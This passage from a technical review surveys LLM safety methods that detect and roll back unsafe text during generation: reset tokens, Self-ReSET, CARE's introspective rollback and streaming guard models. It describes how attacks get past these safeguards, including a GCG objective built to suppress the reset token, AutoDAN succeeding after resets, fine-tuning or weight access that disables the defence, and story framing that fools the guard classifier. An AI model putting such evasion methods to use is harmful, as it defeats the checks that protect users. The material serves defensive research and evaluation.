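| Deletes harmful text and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
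| Deletes harmful text but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes text that was harmless | −0.5 |

If a passage has probability q of being harmful and the model can reliably write a good replacement, deleting the passage earns an average reward of 1.5q − 0.5, while leaving it earns 1 − 2q. Deletion has the higher average reward when q is above 3/7, or about 43%, so the rewards favour deleting some passages that are probably harmless. An answer that was safe from the start also earns the same reward as one that was successfully corrected, although the correction makes the user wait.

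On harmful queries from the chatbot prompts, attack success was 24% to 28% for ordinary models, 14% to 17% after supervised training with the new data, and 1% to 2% after reinforcement learning. Against prefilled answers that turned harmful partway through, supervised training alone reduced attack success from between 68% and 81% to between 3% and 6%. Attack success on the harmful queries was still only 2% to 4% when Sel, Keshava and colleagues replaced a critic that was about 98% accurate with one that was 82% accurate.

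Scores on four academic tests stayed within 0.3 percentage points of those of the ordinary models. The tests cover knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, which should rarely trigger a safety correction, so they don't measure how often the model deletes harmless text about subjects such as drug doses or the history of a war.

### Recovering within the reasoning

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before the answer. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains such models to reconsider safety when their reasoning becomes unsafe and to finish with a safe answer. The method uses no special token and deletes no text.

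During training, the streaming detector Qwen3Guard-Stream checks the model's reasoning. When it flags two tokens in a row, the software cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token and stores the prompt and the unsafe beginning. The model later has to continue from that point. It earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is safe and, for harmless requests, is also not a refusal. The software keeps only the 256 most recent cases, so the model practises on mistakes that it still makes.

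The table shows results before and after training. The second row gives the results of the same reinforcement learning without the stored mistakes.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to WildJailbreak attacks | 48.1% → 91.3% | 48.8% → 94.6% | 56.0% → 95.1% |
| Without the stored mistakes | 70.5% | 87.8% | 82.8% |
| XSTest questions answered | 91.2% → 96.4% | 96.4% → 98.4% | 98.8% → 96.4% |
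| MATH500 | 91.0% → 91.1% | 87.0% → 87.3% | 91.6% → 91.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% → 52.9% | 44.4% → 47.1% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.5% → 37.3% | 24.6% → 25.0% | 47.7% → 46.9% |

Over-refusal decreased for two of the models and rose from 1.2% to 3.6% for Qwen3-8B. The models kept their mathematical ability, including on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. By contrast, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on STAR-1, a small set of safe reasoning examples from outside the model, cut its AIME 2024 score from 60.0% to 46.0%. As with BSAFE, training on outside examples was associated with a large loss of quality, which training on the model's own text avoided.

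The models still often failed to respond safely when a harmful request was disguised. In one set of attacks, the prompt contained reasoning that gradually made a harmful request look harmless. After training, the two DeepSeek models gave safe answers to only 23.5% and 37% of these prompts, up from none before. The detector may have limited what they could learn. In a check of 2,935 pieces of reasoning, it missed 904 unsafe ones, about a third, which would have kept many mistakes out of the training set.

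The reward also depends only on the final answer. A model can work through a harmful method in its reasoning, abandon it before answering and still earn the full reward, so a provider that shows users the reasoning would need another safeguard.

### Compared with an outside detector

A developer can train an outside detector once and use it with many models, but must train each model separately to correct itself. Reset training used 12,260 general preference pairs and only 1,367 about safety. An equal mixture made the models less helpful without making them meaningfully safer. Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback used 300,000 examples and about 800 GPU hours per model, while Self-ReSET used 3,000 prompts and about 150 hours on a faster GPU. All four methods relied on another model during training to find or mark unsafe text, so the trained models can miss the same kinds of unsafe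 text that it misses.

*Any-Depth Alignment* directly compares a trained model with an outside guard model on Gemma 2 9B, though it uses Qi and colleagues' training instead of a reset token. After 500 tokens of a harmful prefilled answer, the trained model refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the dataset. The outside guard, the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4, caught 91% to 95%. But it also flagged 13.2% of harmless exam questions from MMLU and 6.7% of programming tasks, while the trained model refused 0.3% of the exam questions and none of the programming tasks.

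A special token also gives attackers a target. Zhang and colleagues assume that users can't type the reset token or change its logit, but an attacker may still find a prompt that makes the model unlikely to write it. They tested this by extending GCG to search for a suffix that minimises

−log p(harmful text) + Σᵢ max(0, 5 + log p(reset at position i))

The second term becomes zero once the probability of a reset is below e⁻⁵ (about 0.7%) at every position. If the model still resets later, the attack adds the text up to that point to its target and searches again, for up to an hour per prompt.

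| Attack | Llama, attack success | With resets | Answers with a reset | Gemma, attack success | With resets | Answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% | 77.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% | 82.0% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| GCG aimed at the reset token | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% | 82.0% | 27.5% | 34.5% |

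The targeted attack made resets much rarer but did little better than ordinary GCG. Sel, Keshava and colleagues ran a version of this attack against their own models, and its success rate stayed below 5%.

AutoDAN was more effective, even though it does not account for the reset token. On Llama, it succeeded 37.0% of the time, while only 15.5% of answers had no reset. So in at least 21.5% of attempts, the model must have reset and then given a harmful answer anyway. The attack prompt stays in the context after a reset, along with the discarded draft. A provider could prevent this by returning a fixed refusal whenever the model resets, which Zhang and colleagues mention in a footnote. Resets are rare on ordinary prompts, so this should add few refusals there.

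Software can also act on the warning token's probability without waiting for the model to write it, which makes the token harder to suppress. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained models to give the token a high probability throughout harmful text, while keeping their other predictions close to the original. The software flags the text when that probability passes a threshold, which was 0.1% for two models and 1% for a third. If an attacker reduced the probability to 0.7%, the model would almost never write the token, but software using the 0.1% threshold would still flag the text. However, a lower threshold is likely to flag more harmless answers.

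Customers who can fine-tune a model may train away its habit of taking back unsafe text. Xhonneux and colleagues store the warning behaviour in a small add-on to the weights, which the provider can apply again after a customer's fine-tuning. Sel, Li and colleagues instead restrict the fine-tuning, by preserving the model's predictions wherever it gives its backtrack tokens more than a 1% chance. After they fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples, prefilling attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time with this restriction and 80.3% of the time when they protected only the first tokens of each answer.

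As with other decoding-time defences, someone who has the weights can switch this one off. When Sel, Keshava and colleagues blocked the deletion commands in one of their own models, attack success on harmful queries rose from 1% to 18%.

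## Rollback with introspection, 2025

Hu and colleagues presented CARE at NeurIPS in 2025. The method can delete unsafe text and rewrite it without training the base model. A separate guard model triggers the removal of the latest tokens, and the base model's critique of its own draft guides the rewrite.

### What constant subtraction did to safe answers

Hu and colleagues arrived at this design after a pilot study of contrastive decoding. Their base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Their unsafe model was an uncensored version of it, running under ROSE's reverse prompt, which asks for a dishonest and unhelpful assistant that obeys every command. For every token of every answer, the software computed

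z − α × z_unsafe

where z and z_unsafe are the token's logits under the two models, and then sampled from the result. Hu and colleagues raised the intervention strength α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

The questions came from *BeaverTails* (Ji et al., 2023), a dataset of 333,963 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels. As α rose from 0 to 1, the harmful response rate fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. The quality score is a win rate against GPT-4o in which a clear win or loss counts three times as much as a narrow one. On questions that the base model answered safely without intervention, this score fell from 64.5 to nearly 0.

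Those answers had nothing wrong with them, so the method ruined them for no benefit. Hu and colleagues concluded that a defence should act only on malicious requests, and only on the harmful parts of an answer.

### Why the answers collapsed

The formula itself suggests a more specific cause than intervening too often. On most tokens of a harmless answer, a model and its uncensored version should largely agree. If they agree exactly, the subtraction leaves only (1 − α) × z, as in ROSE. Dividing by the temperature T then gives

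(1 − α) × z / T = z / (T / (1 − α))

The subtraction therefore has the same effect as sampling from the unmodified base model at temperature T / (1 − α). Hu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which becomes 1.4 at α = 0.5 and grows without limit as α approaches 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of California is" and both models give logits of 8 to "Sacramento", 4 to "Los", 3 to "San" and 0 to "purple". With only these four candidates and no truncation, the probabilities are as follows.

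| α | Equivalent temperature | "Sacramento" | "purple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.001% |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 98.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 91.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.8 | 68.3% | 3.9% |
| 1 | no limit | 25% | 25% |

At α = 1, the subtraction cancels everything the two models both learned about California. Real models' scores never match exactly, so the choice of token then depends entirely on the small differences between them, as in contrastive decoding without its plausibility mask. Top-k and top-p don't replace the mask here because Hu and colleagues applied them after the subtraction. These filters still remove most bad candidates at moderate α, but at α = 1 the scores no longer distinguish bad candidates from good ones.

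ROSE may have escaped this loss of quality at α = 0.5 because Zhong and colleagues used greedy decoding, which temperature doesn't affect.

DExperts avoids the problem because its formula leaves the base model's logits intact when the auxiliary models agree. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a similar correction for two models:

(1 + β) × z_strong − β × z_weak

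When the models agree, this equals z_strong for any β. O'Brien and Lewis added the leading 1 + β so that changing the strength of the contrast would not also change the temperature.

Subtracting a 1.5-billion-parameter model from LLaMA-65B on every token, with a plausibility mask and greedy decoding, raised accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 51.0% to 57.7% at β = 0.25. Accuracy was still 56.8% at β = 0.5, but fell to 44.6% at β = 1. The smaller model was less capable, not less safe, so these results don't measure harm, but they show that subtracting on every token doesn't have to make answers worse. SecDecoding, which uses DExperts' formula for safety, also left the ratings of Qwen2-7B's ordinary answers almost unchanged. The pilot is therefore good evidence against one formula at high strength, but only weak evidence against contrastive methods in general.

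Some of the pilot's safety gain may come from the same collapse. The classifier does not flag vague instances of harm, so it will usually label an incoherent answer safe.

### The buffer and the loop

CARE intervenes only after a guard model has flagged something. With a buffer of b tokens and a limit of N attempts, it works like this:

1. The base model writes normally. The software holds back the latest b tokens and sends older ones to the user.
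2. After every b/2 new tokens, the guard reads the question and the whole answer so far, including the buffer, and classifies the answer as safe or unsafe.
3. If the answer is unsafe, the software deletes the b tokens in the buffer and removes their entries from the KV cache.
4. The base model writes b replacement tokens with the help of some intervention.
5. The guard checks again. If the answer is still unsafe, the software repeats steps 3 and 4, up to N times.
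6. Normal generation resumes.

Hu and colleagues mostly used b = 40 and N = 5. Suppose the guard passes the answer at token 80 and flags it at token 100. The user has seen the first 60 tokens. The software deletes tokens 61 to 100, including 20 that the guard had already passed. This gives the model a chance to change direction before the point where the problem became obvious.

The buffer causes a delay at the start, while the first 40 tokens accumulate. After that, each new token releases the oldest one to the user, and the text appears at normal speed until something triggers a rewrite. An answer that the guard never flags is exactly what the base model would have written, which is the main advantage over intervening on every token.

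Tokens that have left the buffer are already on the user's screen. If a harmful passage begins at token 50 and the guard first flags it at token 120, tokens 50 to 80 remain in the answer, and the model has to continue from them.

### Having the model criticise its draft

Step 4 can use any intervention, and Hu and colleagues tested several. Resampling generates the tokens again with the same settings. Contrastive decoding uses the pilot's formula, and ARGS adds a reward to the scores of the ten most probable tokens, but here both apply only to the 40 replacement tokens.

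Their own method, introspection, changes the text instead of the scores. After the deletion, the software gives the base model a new prompt containing the user's question and the whole draft, including the deleted part. The software asks the model for a brief self-criticism because it may have written something inappropriate in response to a harmful request. The criticism has to begin "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized".

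The software then puts the criticism into the empty 40-token buffer. If the criticism is too short to fill the buffer, the base model writes the remaining tokens. If it is too long, the software keeps only the first 40 tokens, and the model later continues from there. The criticism becomes part of the answer, so it influences every token that follows. Qi and colleagues had shown that a few words of refusal at the start of an answer could make a model much safer, and introspection puts similar words in the middle.

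The table gives the results with a 40-token buffer and up to five attempts. For contrastive decoding and ARGS, it shows the strongest settings tested, α = 1 and β = 10.

| Intervention after rollback | Harmful response rate | Quality | Average wait tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| ARGS | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Apology phrase alone | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.24 |
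| Self-criticism without a set phrase | 5.79% | 54.72 | 58.26 |
| Introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |
| Introspection beginning "...wait" | 4.44% | 54.72 | 56.05 |

Every harmful response rate here corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 3,021, so the test probably had 3,021 questions. If so, introspection produced 137 harmful answers and contrastive decoding produced 138. The two were about equally safe by this measure, so the reason to prefer introspection is its higher quality score.

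Rollback greatly improved contrastive decoding. When the subtraction applied to every token, quality was 0.01 and the harmful response rate was 6.55%. With rollback, quality was 49.63 and fewer answers were harmful. The 40 replacement tokens are probably still close to nonsense at α = 1, since the formula hasn't changed. The model then goes back to writing normally, apparently without returning to the harmful answer. ARGS, which had a harmful response rate of 11.59% and a quality of 53.12 when it was always on, also improved on both measures with rollback.

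In the pilot, the undefended model's rate was 12.28%, or 371 answers. Resampling each flagged passage, with up to five attempts, reduced this only to 304. Each attempt starts from the same question and opening, and the sampling settings exclude most of the unlikely tokens, so the model tends to write much the same thing again. Resampling also caused the longest wait because it failed more often and needed more attempts.

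### How much the apology contributes

Inserting the phrase "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized" and letting the model continue, without asking it to criticize itself, reduced the harmful response rate to 6.09%, compared with 10.06% for resampling. That reduction was about 70% of the one full introspection achieved. The method also had the shortest wait in the table and needs no extra prompt, so a provider might reasonably prefer it.

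Asking for self-criticism without specifying the opening words gave 5.79%. Combining the two gave 4.53%, which is better than either achieved alone. Hu and colleagues describe this as a synergy, but the gains overlap, since adding them together would bring the rate below 2%.

An apology may also make an answer look safer than it is. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) took answers from pairs of models and added an apologetic sentence to the start of one model's answers, leaving the rest unchanged. They asked 11 language models which answer in each pair was safer. With GPT-4o as the judge, the apology raised a model's win rate by 13 percentage points. Most of the other judges also favoured apologies, though one favoured answers without them.

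They didn't test the classifier that Hu and colleagues used, so the size of any such effect on CARE is unknown. The "...wait" version provides some reassurance, because it does not prescribe an apology and its harmful response rate was slightly lower, at 4.44%. However, the model may well have apologised anyway, because it was still prompted to criticise itself.

Hu and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls randomness, at which the model wrote its criticism. A temperature of 1.1 gave the lowest harmful response rate and the shortest wait, with little effect on quality. Higher temperatures made the results worse.

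### Longer buffers and more attempts

A provider that accepts a longer wait can delete more text at once or allow more attempts. Hu and colleagues compared these options using introspection. In one series, they allowed a single rewrite and increased the buffer from 20 to 60 tokens. In the other, they kept the buffer at 20 tokens and raised the limit on attempts from 1 to 28.

The harmful response rate levelled off at around 4.5% as the number of attempts increased, but longer buffers reduced it to about 1.0% at 120 wait tokens, where it was still falling. One rewrite of 60 tokens was much safer than up to five rewrites of 40 tokens, which left 4.53% of answers harmful. Quality declined gradually with both more attempts and longer buffers.

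There are at least two plausible reasons. A long buffer lets the software go back further, perhaps to before the model started a harmful list or plan, whereas repeated short rewrites all start from the same bad position. A short buffer also leaves little room for the criticism. The phrase "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized" takes up about nine tokens, nearly half of a 20-token buffer, and the software cuts off whatever doesn't fit.

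A longer buffer also means fewer checks, since the guard runs once per half-buffer. But it delays the start of every answer, including answers to harmless questions. At 50 tokens a second, the delay is 1.2 seconds with a 60-token buffer and 0.8 seconds with a 40-token buffer.

The figure of 120 wait tokens is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' definition. With a 60-token buffer and one rewrite, the wait is 60 × (1 + 1) = 120 tokens, the maximum for that setting. The average over all answers could reach 120 only if every answer needed a rewrite. Perhaps this comparison counts only the answers that triggered a rewrite. In that case, the 120 tokens can't be compared with the 57.06 in the main results, which seems to average over all answers.

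### A single rewrite without further checks

Hu and colleagues also tested a lower-compute version of CARE that rolls back at most once. After the first flag, it deletes the buffer, stops checking, and keeps the intervention on until the end of the answer. They ran this version only with contrastive decoding.

At α = 1, the reduced version had a harmful response rate of 3.54%, compared with 4.57% for the full version, but quality fell from 49.63 to 45.41. At α = 0.75, it was worse on both measures, with a harmful response rate of 9.57% against 7.32%. Hu and colleagues suggest that one strong and consistent intervention may be more robust than several short ones. Another possibility is that, at α = 1, the rest of each flagged answer becomes incoherent, and the classifier doesn't count incoherent text as harmful.

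The paper reports a wait of about 39.9 tokens for the lighter version at every strength, 31% to 40% less than for the full version. This figure appears to leave out the rewrite. Under the paper's own formula, b × (1 + r), an answer with one rewrite has a wait of 80 tokens, so the average can stay at 40 only if the software never rewrites anything.

The other results give a rough estimate of the true figure. The undefended model's finished answers were harmful 12.28% of the time, so at least about that share of answers should trigger a rollback. The first flag in an answer comes before any intervention, so the share of answers with a flag should be about the same for every method. That share can't be much above 36%, because the apology phrase alone needed only 0.36 rewrites per answer on average. These two limits put the average wait between about 45 and 54 tokens. The saving at α = 1 would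 then be 6% to 22%, not the reported 31%. The version that calls the guard less often still saves a good deal of computation.

### One classifier in two roles

HarmBench's classifier, a model with 13 billion parameters, is the guard that triggers the rollbacks, and it also measures the harmful response rate. If it wrongly passes a harmful passage during generation, it will probably pass the finished answer too, and the answer won't be counted as harmful.

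A finished answer will therefore normally count as harmful only if the software ran out of attempts or if harmful text appeared after the last check. The 4.53% roughly measures how often introspection failed to produce an answer that this particular classifier would pass. It doesn't measure how often people would find the answers harmful.

A low harmful response rate means little by itself, because a simple filter could also achieve one. If a provider waited for each complete answer and replaced it with a stock refusal whenever the classifier flagged it, the measured rate would be about zero, and roughly 12% of answers to these questions would become refusals. Hu and colleagues didn't include this comparison. To improve on such a filter, CARE would have to let users start reading sooner and give them something more useful than a refusal, and a fair test would measure both.

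Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, checked the classifier against human labels on 100 answers, half of them harmful. It missed 12% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 22% of the safe ones. These rates can't apply directly to CARE's tests, because 22% false alarms would have pushed every measured rate to at least 22%, and even the undefended model's was only 12.28%. The misses matter more here, and they became more common when Eiras and colleagues added harmless text to the end of a harmful answer. One such addition raised the miss rate to 24%, and a very long one raised it to 94%. CARE's corrected answers can be similar, with a harmful passage that had already left the buffer followed by a long stretch of safe advice.

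Retrying until a classifier approves also selects for the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier misses 12% of harmful passages and its errors are independent, a model that writes something harmful on all five attempts gets at least one past it 47% of the time (1 − 0.88⁵). Errors on similar passages are probably related, which would lower this figure, but each retry still gives a harmful passage another chance to pass.

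*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents the same problem in attacks. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for open models' answers to harmful requests, using only answers that an automatic judge had rated harmful. On a balanced set of these difficult cases, four safety classifiers did little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified requests, and on 58% of a larger Gemma model's answers. One attack generated up to 10,000 answers per request and counted as successful if the judge rated any of them harmful. In one comparison it appeared the most successful, but it came last once the researchers corrected for answers that the judge had wrongly flagged.

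That attack benefits from false alarms rather than the misses that benefit CARE. The test cases were also much harder than typical answers to BeaverTails questions, so they don't show that CARE's results are near chance, but they do show that a classifier can perform well on a standard test and still fail on the borderline text that repeated attempts tend to produce.

A second judge would make the results more convincing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), also from Alibaba's Qwen team, trains a model on feedback from its guard, then scores that model with two other models instead of the guard. It also reruns CARE with a streaming detector and separate judges.

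### What the quality score covers

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers to the BeaverTails questions on criteria that include helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and creativity, but not safety. A full answer to a risky question may therefore beat a cautious one, and a method that correctly makes the model more cautious may lose points. Introspection scored 2.39 points below resampling, but these results can't show how much of that gap comes from damage to answer quality and how much from appropriate caution.

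The scores are also surprisingly high. With resampling, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.34 against GPT-4o, so GPT-4o on balance rated a small open model's answers higher than its own. GPT-4o may have refused more of these questions or answered them more briefly.

CARE should do little damage on ordinary questions, because it leaves an answer alone unless the guard flags it. How often the guard flags ordinary answers depends on its false-alarm rate and on their length, since it checks longer answers more times. With a 40-token buffer, a 400-token answer goes through about 20 checks. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, nearly 10% of such answers would have at least one. Hu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate and no tests on programming, mathematics or general conversation.

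### The delay that wait tokens leave out

Introspection makes users wait 57.06 tokens on average. Filling the buffer at the start takes 40 tokens and affects everyone. The other 17 come from rewriting, which happens an average of 0.43 times per answer and delays only a minority of users. Someone whose answer uses all five attempts waits 240 tokens, or 4.8 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

These figures exclude the guard, which is nearly twice as large as the base model. In the tests, the guard stayed in ordinary memory or on disk, and the software moved it to the graphics processor for each check. At two bytes per parameter, the guard takes up 26 gigabytes, so even at 25 gigabytes a second, moving it would add about a second to each check. Generating the 20 tokens between checks takes only 0.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. A commercial provider would presumably keep the guard loaded, which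 would remove this delay but tie up expensive memory.

The guard also has to process the conversation. Caching lets it reuse its computation for the earlier part of the answer, but its rules come after the answer in the prompt, so it has to process them again at every check. Hu and colleagues suggest a smaller guard or a schedule that adjusts how often it runs.

Measuring delay in wait tokens particularly understates the delay from ARGS. In CARE, ARGS uses the guard's score for each candidate token as its reward, so considering ten candidates for each of 40 replacement tokens requires 400 evaluations by a 13-billion-parameter model. The reported wait counts those 40 tokens like any others.

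Introspection has a smaller hidden delay. The request for self-criticism begins with new wording, so the base model can't reuse its KV cache and must process the question and draft again. The model may also write more criticism than fits in the buffer, and the formula omits the excess. The delay should be a fraction of a second for a short conversation, but it grows with the length of the draft.

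### Apologies in the finished answer

Hu and colleagues describe the correction process as invisible to the user. The user doesn't see the deletion, at least for text still in the buffer, but does see an apology for the deleted text, because the apology becomes part of the answer. The text before the apology can also stop mid-sentence, because the software always removes a fixed number of tokens.

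The paper gives three examples of this. In one, a user asks how to make a walkway slippery. The answer begins to list methods, apologises and switches to advice on making the walkway less slippery. It ends by mentioning the user's reason for "wanting to reduce slipperiness", although the user had asked how to increase it.

In another, a user wants to find out where a girl he likes lives. The model apologises three times and starts a new numbered list each time. It keeps suggesting that he ask mutual friends and look at her social media, with more warnings attached. The guard worked as intended, but the user had to read several versions of the same ideas. *RBCBF*, a rollback method from 2026, starts from the problem that unsafe text recurs after each correction.

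A provider could hide the apology and show only what follows it, while leaving it in the model's context. The user would wait slightly longer, because the hidden tokens still take time to generate. Hu and colleagues didn't test this.

### When every attempt fails

If none of the N attempts passes the guard, CARE marks the intervention as a failure and continues generating, so harmful text can reach the user even though the guard has flagged it repeatedly. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee safety, and they suggest a fixed refusal after the last attempt as future work. This would be simple to add and would remove most of the remaining 4.53%, because the guard has already flagged those answers.

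They also acknowledge that rollback reduces but does not remove the conflict between safety, quality and delay, and that the right balance depends on the application. The most serious limit they name is CARE's dependence on the guard. If an attacker finds wording that the guard classifies as safe, the rollback never starts, and CARE offers no more protection than the base model alone. They respond that a provider can replace the guard as better ones appear.

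An attacker who knew about CARE could ask for the answer in a form that the guard handles badly. Eiras and colleagues found that rewriting harmful answers as stories raised the share that HarmBench's classifier missed from 12% to 36%, although nobody had designed the stories to deceive it. CARE's tests did not measure this risk. They used a single 7-billion-parameter model and BeaverTails questions without any added jailbreak, so their results can't be compared with SafeDecoding's against GCG or PAIR.

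## Streaming detectors and a comparison with safety training, 2025 to 2026

CARE works only as well as its guard, which can miss harmful text, flag it too late or flag harmless text. Hu and colleagues' guard was also a large model that had to run again after every 20 tokens. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built streaming detectors for this job. These detectors check each token or sentence as it arrives and usually need much less computation per check.

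### Stream Qwen3Guard

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two kinds of guard, each available in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Generative Qwen3Guard classifies a complete prompt or answer, while Stream Qwen3Guard classifies an answer token by token. Both can label text safe, unsafe or controversial. Text is controversial if its harm depends on the context or on the provider's policy. A provider can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

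Stream Qwen3Guard is a Qwen3 language model with small classifiers, called heads, attached to its last layer. For each token of the answer, the model computes a final hidden state h, and the head turns it into three probabilities, one for each label:

x = LayerNorm(W₁ × h)

risk = softmax(W₂ × x)

W₁ and W₂ are matrices learned in training, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range. A similar output predicts the type of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and another head classifies the user's prompt before the answer begins.

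The streaming guard processes each token once. To measure how much processing this avoids, the Qwen team also simulated running the generative guard on the whole answer so far after every 32 new tokens. For an answer of 3,200 tokens, the generative guard runs 100 times and processes about 162,000 tokens, about 50 times as many as the streaming guard. Caching would narrow the gap, but the team did not include it in the simulation.

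Training such a head requires a label for every token, and people often disagree about exactly where an answer becomes harmful. The Qwen team therefore produced the labels automatically from answers already labelled unsafe or controversial:

1. They cut the answer after each token and had several language models write continuations.
2. Generative Qwen3Guard judged each completed text. If it found at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate.
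3. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, judged the cut text by itself, under instructions not to predict what would come next.
4. The first token to meet both conditions marked the start of the harm. That token and all later ones received the answer's label, and all earlier ones counted as safe.

Step 2 resembles how Mudgal and colleagues defined the value of an unfinished answer. By itself, it would place the start too early. Suppose a jailbroken model has written "Here are the steps:" and 95% of the continuations are dangerous. Those words are harmless, so step 3 delays the label until something dangerous appears.

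The head can wrongly flag a single token, so the software raises an alarm only when the head labels two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial. This delays a correct alarm by one token.

The Qwen team measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. On seven English sets of answers, the streaming guards scored 79.2, 81.8 and 81.1 in order of size, and the generative guards scored 82.0, 83.7 and 83.9. Judging unfinished text therefore lowered the score by about two points for the middle model and nearly three for the other two. All these averages are somewhat too high, because they use the better result from strict or loose mode on each set. A provider would have to choose a mode without knowing the right answers.

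Timing matters as much as accuracy for rollback. Human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and the guard's first alarm fell within that sentence in 86.0% of them. The team had discarded answers the annotators disagreed on, so this test leaves out some of the hardest cases.

Detection was slower when the text included the model's reasoning, which is long and loosely organised. The guard detected the harm within 128 tokens in 66.8% of 569 such cases. If a provider displays the reasoning and uses a 40-token buffer, an alarm raised 128 tokens after the harm begins comes after the user has been shown the first 88 of those tokens.

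### Alarms that come too early or too late

An early alarm lets the software go back to a point before a harmful plan has formed, but the detector has less evidence to judge from. A sentence containing "overdose" may turn out to be about preventing one. Waiting for the rest of the sentence would make this clear, but it would require a longer buffer or let more harmful text reach the screen.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, compared alarms with human judgement in finer detail than the Qwen team had. Annotators marked the first explicitly harmful token in each of 300 unsafe answers. The 8-billion-parameter Stream Qwen3Guard and another trained detector, SCM-7B, tended to raise the alarm well before that token. According to Fang and colleagues, this happens because training on token labels teaches a detector to react to isolated keywords.

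This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 86.0%. If a sentence becomes explicit only at its last word, an alarm on its first word counts as correct by the Qwen team's measure but early by Fang and colleagues'. All 300 answers were unsafe, so stopping them early did no harm in itself. But a detector that reacts to keywords may also react to the same words in harmless answers, and a test on only unsafe answers can't measure how often that happens.

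Fang and colleagues' own detector, also called NExT-Guard, needs no token labels. It applies a sparse autoencoder to the hidden states of an ordinary guard. The autoencoder re-expresses each hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and many features correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers recorded each feature's highest activation in a set of safe and unsafe texts and scored the feature by

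s = (average in unsafe texts − average in safe texts) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

A feature with averages of 3.0 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 1.0. NExT-Guard keeps the highest-scoring features, typically 32. For each new token, it multiplies each feature's activation by its score, adds up the results and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold.

The distribution of its alarm times closely matched that of the human marks, but the two can match even if many individual alarms come at the wrong moment.

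NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 84.3 on three sets of answers, compared with 77.0 for the best trained streaming detector. Nearly all of that lead comes from the SafeRLHF dataset, where it scored 88.8 against 63.7. The two were almost level on Aegis2.0, and NExT-Guard was behind on BeaverTails, at 81.2 against 84.6. The Qwen3Guard scores also appear to be for loose mode. On the Aegis prompts, for example, the 8-billion-parameter generative guard scores 75.0 in this comparison, close to the 76.0 that the Qwen team reported for loose mode. The team reported 91.4 for strict mode, which would beat NExT-Guard's 88.9. Fang and colleagues don't report over-refusal rates or delay.

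### Predicting the rest of the answer

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, kept the early alarm and added a second opinion. Their system starts with the smallest Stream Qwen3Guard. When the guard flags a token, a second version of the same model, with an extra set of trained weights, does three things:

1. It writes a short prediction of how the answer will continue.
2. It reasons about whether the text so far and the predicted continuation are safe together.
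3. It gives a verdict.

The software blocks the answer only if the first alarm and the verdict are both "unsafe". To train the second model, the researchers cut answers at random points and had GPT-4o write the predictions and the reasoning. They then discarded predictions that did not fit the real continuation.

The table shows results with GPT-4o as the base model. Attack success is averaged over four jailbreak methods, and over-refusal is averaged over four sets of sensitive but harmless requests.

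| Detector | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stream Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| Stream Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 23.9% | 11.4% |
| FreoStream, 0.6 billion parameters | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| FreoStream without the second check | 12.0% | 28.7% |

The second check removed about three quarters of the over-refusals and raised attack success by only half a percentage point. With DeepSeek-R1 as the base model, FreoStream had a lower over-refusal rate than the small Qwen guard (9.4% versus 19.4%) and a lower attack success rate (6.4% versus 8.6%). The requests used to measure over-refusal were chosen to sound dangerous, so the rate in everyday use should be much lower. The paper gives no rates for the undefended models, and some of the refusals may come from the models themselves.

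The lower attack success comes from further training of the first guard, and the paper's explanation for it is doubtful. Wang and colleagues compute two gradients, which show how to change the guard's weights. One, g_s, comes from token labels, and the other, g_r, comes from the reasoning examples. They keep only the part of g_r that points in the same direction as g_s:

c = (g_r · g_s) / |g_s|²

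new update = g_s + c × g_s = (1 + c) × g_s

The result is a multiple of g_s. Unless the software does this calculation separately for different groups of weights, the reasoning examples change the size of each training step but not its direction. Much of the improvement may therefore come from extra training on token labels, which the researchers obtained from the largest Stream Qwen3Guard. They did not test that training by itself.

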